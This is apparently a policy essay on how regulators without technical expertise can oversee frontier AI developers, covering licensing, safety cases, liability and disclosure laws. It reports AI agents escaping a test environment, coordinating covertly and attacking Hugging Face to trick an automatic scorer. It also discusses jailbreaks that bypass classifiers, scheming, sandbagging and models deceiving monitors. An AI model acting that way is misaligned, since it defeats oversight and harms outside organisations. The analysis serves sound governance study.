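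Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 and kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day with a new classifier. By Anthropic's measurements, the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than the old one.

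Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the shutdown. The official's account could still be right, because strong safeguards can have a flaw worth fixing. But the summary is Anthropic's, and CAISI has an obvious interest in staying on good terms with a company whose models it tests by agreement.

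The dispute also led Anthropic to start drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone could discover it. An official with no technical training could use the score to tell a minor jailbreak from an emergency, provided someone competent and independent had done the scoring.

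### The request to OpenAI

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). This was the first time the US government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch.

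OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", The Information reported. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of process permanent, saying it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, the model could find flaws in web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

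CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This was formally true, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

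Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had an incentive to praise officials who could delay his next model. Still, the delay lasted only about two weeks, and people used that time to test and change the product.

### Ignorance, law or politics

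If officials' ignorance explains the harshness of the June order, we would expect them to make demands that no developer could meet, because people who can't tell a small failure from a large one are likely to ask for no failures at all. There is some evidence of this. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls that standard unattainable in practice, and Anthropic warned that applying it to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

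The government did have technical experts at CAISI and the NSA, and within three weeks both were rejecting particular repairs as inadequate. But nothing obliged the people making the decision to wait for these experts or follow their advice, so hiring more experts wouldn't have solved the problem by itself.

The lack of a suitable law explains more. Testing was still voluntary for developers, even after Trump's order of 2 June. Once Anthropic had refused a voluntary withdrawal, officials who believed the danger was real had few options between further persuasion and an export control. Anthropic had wanted a law that let the government block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process. The OpenAI case fits this explanation. OpenAI cooperated, so officials got a gradual release and a series of changes without a legal order. Yet the law did not force Lutnick to include citizens of allied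 countries, and his reported remark to Amodei suggests that he wasn't looking for a milder option.

Politics probably made the response harsher. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", which concerns attitude as much as risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order baffling when the same government was loosening controls on chip sales to China, as Just Security noted.

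Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 support him to some extent, because a grudge against Anthropic can't explain why officials also held back OpenAI's model, especially when Altman was on good enough terms with the president to sit beside him at the G7 summit that month. A grudge could explain why OpenAI got a request and weeks of discussion while Anthropic got 90 minutes. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's model was already on the market and OpenAI's was not, so delay looked more dangerous in Anthropic's case. Most of what is known about the motives comes from unnamed officials and company sources defending their own side, so it remains uncertain how much was politics and how much was genuine alarm.

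The first order fits the argument that regulators without expertise can only tell developers to slow down or stop, but later events fit it less well. Officials learned of a specific fault from Amazon, and their own specialists judged the repairs. In less than three weeks, officials went from ordering the models offline to telling Anthropic that a fix wasn't good enough. They also needed Anthropic's help, which they got by shutting down its best products.

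It is harder to say whether officials asked for the right change. The new classifier fixed a dangerous vulnerability if Amazon's technique would have let attackers use Fable's full hacking ability on harder targets. But if Anthropic is right that any cheap model could do the same, several agencies spent weeks on a change whose main effect is to make Fable more frustrating for programmers to use.

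## Making developers prove safety or pay for harm

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline and then had to work out when they were safe enough to put back online. A law could have put most of that work on Anthropic. Officials don't need to know how to make a model safe if the developer has to prove its safety before release or pay for any harm it causes.

Requiring developers to prove safety is the best reply to the claim that officials without technical expertise can only say "slow down", because the overseer doesn't have to know what to change. It assumes that checking a proof is easier than producing one. This is true of a sudoku, which anyone can check in a minute, but less obviously true of a safety argument, since a bad one can look convincing to someone who doesn't know the subject.

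### Approval on evidence

The usual model is American drug law. Until 1962, a company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after filing an application unless the FDA objected. One of the first applications Frances Kelsey reviewed as a new FDA medical officer was for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, as Clarke recounts in *50 Years Ago*, and the company pressed her to approve it too, but she refused. In 1961, reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of European children.

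Kelsey noticed that the company had sent her more anecdotes than clinical evidence, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. She could see this without knowing what thalidomide does to an unborn child. Congress built the 1962 law around this kind of judgement. Manufacturers now had to prove, with well-controlled studies by qualified experts, that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA got 180 days to decide, and nobody could sell the drug until the agency approved it.

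The change of default matters most when the regulator is weak. Before 1962, a drug went through if an overworked reviewer did nothing, but afterwards inaction blocked it. When officials can't tell good evidence from bad, the default partly determines whether they approve too much or too little.

A regulator's power to refuse approval also changes what companies do well before the regulator uses it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug makers test more than they otherwise would. The companies also want the regulator's trust for their next application, because the newest drugs earn the most. Frontier developers depend on their newest products too, so the same pressure might work on them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out, and that understanding of AI could improve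 in the same way.

But the FDA has always relied on experts. The 1962 law also required it to re-examine the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first evaluation of more than 3,400 of them. By 1984 the programme had found more than a thousand products ineffective. A few cases are still open, and those drugs may stay on sale in the meantime. A regulator can therefore bring in outside experts for a very large job, but the work may continue after the people who started it have left.

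The FDA's drug centre still had 4,888 employees at the end of 2025, after losing more than a thousand in a little over a year, according to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*. Drug companies' fees supply about 70% of the money for reviewing drugs, ITIF estimates in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). The fees pay for expertise, but the AI Now Institute warns that they also give the industry leverage over its reviewers.

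An AI regulator might struggle to work the way Kelsey did. She could spot missing evidence because medical researchers already had a fair idea of what good evidence looks like. Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, for example, and can measure it and estimate how often it will occur. Officials have no comparable list of harms for frontier AI.

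Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that no theory connects an AI model's answers in a test to its answers later. Car crash tests have such a theory in physics, which is why a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at 30. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. If every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing any request with that word. It may then explain how to build a bomb to a child who leaves the word out.

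The contrast with medicine is probably overstated. Doctors use many drugs whose effects nobody fully understands, and trials still work because future patients resemble the people in the trial. A developer could also test a model on a representative sample of real requests and learn a lot about how it behaves in ordinary use. The comparison fails for attackers because, unlike patients, they search for requests that the testers missed.

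Approval at release may also come too late. A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but somebody could steal a model that fails its tests and use it. To prevent that, the regulator would have to approve the training run, before there is a finished model to collect evidence about. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for taking approval of frontier models seriously, says that much work has to come first.

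Once a product is on sale, companies have less reason to keep producing evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Still, a formal process has advantages that don't depend on the officials' ability. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes an FDA for AI, complained after the June order that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It thought a process set up by Congress, with public reasons and a right of appeal, would at least be more predictable. Published reasons would also let outside experts point out officials' mistakes, which they could barely do in June.

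### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence shows that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and other industries later adopted it. The state sets the goal and the company explains how it will meet that goal, so officials can check the explanation for flaws and don't have to write a rule for every component.

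Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies, and UK AISI has drafted templates. DeepMind also published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

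*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the safety case. The six reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and for some it was their first safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind.

Many of the problems the reviewers found had nothing to do with how neural networks work. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to make decisions or had written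 it as research.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a bad software change. The Knight loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents that involved no stealth, so they don't settle how much stealth a saboteur would need. But they show how much damage one accepted change can do, and an official who follows the business news could have raised them.

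Judging the tests took more specialised knowledge. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. Among other gaps, DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

A safety case therefore reduces the expertise a regulator needs mainly by putting the developer's assumptions on paper, where people with other kinds of knowledge can challenge them. It helps even more if the regulator can reject a bad one. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected this one for leaving out essential information before spending time on the rest. DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing a document that outsiders could criticise when no law required it to.

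A bad safety case can also reassure people who ought to worry. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

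These organisations had enough engineers and still produced a worthless safety case for an aircraft, so a regulator without engineers would have little chance of noticing a worthless one for an AI model. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers are moving towards it, because their safety cases mostly rely on tests of the finished model finding nothing wrong. Aircraft makers' safety cases rest on design decisions made years earlier as well as on tests. To check such decisions at an AI company, a reviewer would have to follow development from the start, which takes more time and knowledge than reading a report at the end.

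### Rules on how a company manages risk

A law can also demand less than proof of safety by requiring a developer to write and follow a plan for finding and reducing the risks of its own work. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to write, submit and follow plans for testing for and preventing "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

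An official can do a good part of the checking without knowing much about AI. If the plan promises a test before each release, the official can check that each release has a test report dated before it. Someone who has inspected food factories could probably do this well.

A company can faithfully follow a useless plan, and an official who spends all day matching dates to signatures may never ask whether the tests were any good. A law that punishes broken promises also gives the company a reason to promise very little. For example, no inspector could show that a developer broke a promise to "take appropriate steps" when a model looks dangerous.

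Comparing the companies' plans would help somewhat. If four developers test whether their models can help make a biological weapon and a fifth doesn't, an official can ask why without knowing any biology. But comparing plans wouldn't catch a mistake that all the developers make. Carpenter and Ezell recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests of how banks would cope with bad times didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

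*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists ways to make a plan harder to ignore, without endorsing any. A developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or bring in independent safety auditors for its riskiest decisions. The White House accord contains similar arrangements, but without the force of law. These measures put somebody with technical knowledge in a position to object, though they don't guarantee that anyone will listen.

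### Regulating the company instead of the model

A government has to decide which models or companies its rules cover. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

Part of their case is that a threshold based on training computation soon goes out of date. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Officials would also have to decide whether training includes the computation wasted when a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, or the computation another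 model used to write the training data. Companies would have good reason to favor answers that kept them just under the threshold.

A law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because a developer could avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep a model under control. A developer might own one model that is good at acting on its own and another with extensive knowledge of dangerous viruses, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where bad management can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. By contrast, a pill that has already left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

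Regulating companies rather than models appeals to a government short of expertise mainly because officials already know how to read company accounts. The two authors say generalist lawmakers can keep track of which companies are at the frontier more easily than they can follow the models. A company rule could also require regular reports, so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

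A developer might try to escape the rules by splitting into several companies that each spend less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that such a split would be easy to spot among so few frontier developers. They have no good answer to the other main objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies below the limit. If that happened, they would still want special rules for the leading developers, and would also want society to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

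Officials also can't tell from a spending limit whether what they find inside the company is safe. For comparison, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and bank regulators collect hundreds or even thousands of figures on each institution every quarter. If AI supervision needed even a small fraction of that effort, it would need many people who can understand what they are reading.

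### Liability and compulsory insurance

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees that officials can't know enough to write good rules for fast-moving technology, but doesn't conclude that they should slow it down. Dickinson would mostly rely on existing general law, including the law that lets injured people sue for compensation. New rules for each technology tend to go out of date and to protect the companies that helped shape them.

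Under this approach, the developer decides how careful to be and pays if its carelessness hurts somebody. No official has to approve anything in advance. A court's job is easier than a regulator's in one important way, because the court looks at something that has already happened and doesn't have to imagine everything a model might do.

A court may still have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, which brings back most of the technical questions. Each side hires experts, and a judge or jury with no training in AI decides whom to believe. Lawmakers could avoid this with strict liability, which makes the developer pay even if it was careful. The court then has to decide only who caused the harm and how large it was.

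Proving what caused a harm can be very hard. If criminals use an AI model to write the code for an attack on a hospital, the hospital may never find out which model they used. If it does, the developer can reply that any other model would have worked as well. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models would support that defence in at least some cases. AI Now Institute adds that an AI product may contain parts from several suppliers, which makes it harder to trace the fault to one of them.

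The other limit is that a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and that a $5 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.1%. The precaution reduces the expected harm from $10 billion to $1 billion, so society should want it. But a developer with only $100 billion to lose would be spending $5 billion to cut its own expected loss by $900 million, from $1 billion to $100 million.

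More generally, a developer that cares only about money will spend up to

*q* × Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*),

where Δ*p* is how much the precaution lowers the probability of disaster, *H* is the harm, *A* is the most the developer can pay, and *q* is the chance that the victims win in court. Society would want it to spend up to Δ*p* × *H*. The two amounts are the same only if the developer can pay for everything and the victims are certain to win. If they have an even chance, the $900 million in the example shrinks to $450 million. A child with forty dollars in a savings account has the same problem: the threat of paying for damage may protect the saucepan, but it does little for the house. And if everybody is dead, nobody sues.

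Lawmakers could raise *A* by making developers buy insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. The regulator then only has to check that each developer has a policy and that the insurer can afford to honour it. In the example, even if victims were certain to win, the precaution would be worth buying only if the developer and its insurers could together pay about $556 billion.

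Insurers would also have to know what to charge. Carpenter and Ezell mention that whole industries model the damage from hurricanes and tornadoes. Nobody has comparable records of AI disasters, so an insurer might guess, charge far too much, or refuse to cover the worst cases. A weak regulator could easily miss such a refusal and accept a certificate for a policy that excludes cyberattacks. It might also accept one from an insurer that the developer owns.

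### How much expertise each device saves

Liability saves officials the most work, and it may be enough for ordinary, provable harms that the developer can afford to pay for. Courts and insurers then make the technical judgments, which is much easier when the harm has already happened or past claims show how likely it is. They have neither advantage with the largest disasters, so handing them the judgments does little to solve the problem. Proposals to give developers legal protection in return for private certification would hand the judgments to the certifier instead.

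Regulating companies instead of models greatly reduces the expertise regulators need to decide whom to watch, but only slightly reduces what they need to judge those companies' conduct. Under rules about risk plans, generalists can catch a company that breaks its promises, but only specialists can tell that the promises were too weak. With approval and safety cases, the developer does the research and officials don't have to invent safeguards. They still need reviewers who can tell when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, and there is less agreement in AI than in medicine about what good evidence is.

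Regulators therefore mostly don't need to understand how to fix a model. An official can send back a safety case because it doesn't say who will use the model. That is more useful feedback than "slow down", and giving it requires no knowledge of neural networks. But the official can't safely approve the next version without help from someone who has that knowledge and doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

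## How regulators find out what developers are doing

A developer knows which models it is training, what its tests showed and what has gone wrong, while a regulator starts out knowing only what the developer has announced. Economists call this information asymmetry. Hiring experts doesn't remove it, because even experts can't assess a model they don't know about.

Governments can learn more about what developers are doing cheaply, by reading what companies publish, or expensively, by stationing officials inside a company for years. Options between these in cost include compulsory filings, incident reports, whistleblowers, questions that companies must answer, and access to the models themselves. Most of these methods depend less on officials' knowledge of neural networks than on whether officials know what to ask for and whether the company itself knows the answer.

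### What developers have to publish and report

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish important changes within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new frontier model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these duties with those in the EU's AI Act.

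An official with no technical training can notice that a document is missing. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and many have published one with little detail or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same official would find it much harder to notice what a company has left out of a document that looks complete.

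Confidential filings can include information a company wouldn't want its competitors to read. Large developers must send both states a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. The states don't get the test results behind the summary, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let officials check whether it is accurate.

New York also has a register. A large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. California's officials have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers. That is fairly easy when the developers are few and famous, but officials could overlook a well-funded newcomer that trains models for a long time before it has anything to sell.

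The American columns below are based on Kwon and Casper, who describe the laws as of January 2026. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to come forward | Nobody; there is no register | Large developers, every two years | Providers of models with systemic risk |
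| Regular filings | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Safety framework, and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk on the market |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for some safety staff, and an anonymous channel inside the company | No equivalent provisions | An online tool for reporting to the AI Office |
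| Ways to check what a company says | None in the law | None in the law | Binding questions (Article 91) and tests of the model (Article 92) |

New York gives companies a fifth as much time as California does to report an incident. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in the summer of 2026 that mattered more than the length of the deadline.

### How late outsiders learned of the Hugging Face break-in

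OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. An unreleased research prototype led the attack that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began selling to the public during the attack, also took part.

The agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. They turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that studied the agents' records, concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into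 accepting those answers. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and the two early warnings come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet |
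| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents moving around the network; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 8–13 July | The main attack takes place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |
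| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |

The public learned who was responsible about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff saw the first warning sign. European officials found out only slightly earlier. They told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, but OpenAI itself had found out only about a day before its announcement.

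OpenAI seems to have disclosed late because it was slow to discover what had happened. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems only when it reviewed more than 140,000 past test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, later said that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

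A shorter deadline would have made no difference. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found the evidence, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI had made the incident public before either date. If the clock had started with the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour report would have reached officials eight days before the main attack, and a 15-day report would have arrived near the attack's peak.

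Neither state clearly requires a report on that kind of near miss. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so even the break-in might not count. The European threshold is also vague. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Requiring reports of near misses would fill some of this gap, but it would also produce many reports, and someone would have to pick out the important ones.

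The August reports also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR thanked the company for sharing about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes both early warnings. OpenAI's own 37-page report does not include the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

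Whistleblowers can tell officials what a company would rather keep quiet. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to report back monthly on what they are doing about them. The EU AI Office has its own reporting tool, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* noted. At least two groups of OpenAI employees saw warning signs before the attack, so somebody could have told an outsider. But people blow the whistle when they think something is badly wrong, and the on-call staff on 27 June had decided the evaluation could continue.

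### What the EU asked

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer without waiting for a report or a leak. This covers the safety documents that the developer has to keep and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. In each request, the Commission has to give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

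The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in these dealings (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August. The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post about EU enforcement that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of the 29th, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* mentions.

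The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

A competent lawyer could have written most of these questions, such as who outside the company tested a model and for how long. But judging whether three weeks of testing through a restricted connection was enough takes some knowledge of neural networks. Generalists can therefore use the AI Act's information powers to start an inquiry, and will need specialists to help evaluate the answers.

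The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and it can fine the company only if that one also goes unanswered. The companies answered. On 6 November, while the AI Office was still analysing the replies, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

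The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are sensible questions, but it is striking that a regulator with binding powers was still asking for the number of incidents three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. The threat of a fine gives a company a good reason not to lie, but much less reason to volunteer information that nobody has asked for.

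Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can examine a company's model if the information the company provides is insufficient, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers are doing. When it chooses experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

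On paper this is far more than the Commission had in the spring, when it met Anthropic several times and still couldn't get access to Mythos. But in late November it was still only asking questions. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much compute a company has used. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had made a similar appeal before enforcement began, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

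### Models that never leave the company

Most of these laws work best when a company sells a product. Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. None of this happens with a model that only the developer's staff can use, which may be more dangerous. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more freedom, and may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. They also help build the next generation of models, so their use inside the company affects the models everyone else gets later.

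Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Regulators normally have to establish that the law covers an activity before they can demand information about it. But to show that the law covers an internal model, they may need to know how much compute went into it, what it can do and what the staff use it for.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But officials would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on releasing a model without complying would have no effect on a model that the developer kept for internal use. If the bill passed, a developer could break the law for years before anybody noticed, unless an employee spoke up.

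SB 53 and the RAISE Act do better because they explicitly mention internal use. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so the developer decides whether it refers to the number of employees, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

The position in Europe is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think these duties would still cover most internal models that a developer seriously relies on, because a model may count as being on the market if it is part of a system the company "puts into service" for its own use. No one has tested this reading. Even if it is right, the AI Office would get a detailed report only on models that are for sale. For a purely internal model, it would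 see the company's general safety framework and eventually learn of any serious incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this problem. The Next Web noted that the model that carried out most of the attack had never been on the market, so the duty to report might not have covered it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The case for reporting is stronger here because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved, and the next incident may not involve one. Experts have doubted whether the AI Act covers testing before release. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official replied that it could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the European market. On that view, the Commission gains its authority only when the model escapes, which is too late to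 prevent the escape.

Developers also keep changing their internal models. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. Each change is small, and the developer's own criteria don't require it to report small changes. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody considered in January. The quarterly summary would then give officials a somewhat imprecise and outdated description of the model.

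Lawmakers could avoid the circular problem by basing the duty on something outsiders can see before they know anything about the model, such as a company's spending on AI development or its purchases of computing power. Any company above the limit would have to send the regulator a regular list of its large models, including those that only its own staff use, and say what each one can connect to. Officials could compare the list with the company's computing bills. They would need help from an engineer, but not one who could build the models. Proving that a company had left a model off the list would also be fairly easy, whereas officials could argue for years about the meaning of "extensively".

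### Officials who stay

A list shows only what existed when it was written. A government can follow what happens between lists through supervision, in which officials may demand information at any time and have discretion to act on what they learn. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that this approach has worked in fields where companies know more than the government does, such as aviation and nuclear power. If so, those fields are evidence that an overseer doesn't have to match the expertise of the people it oversees.

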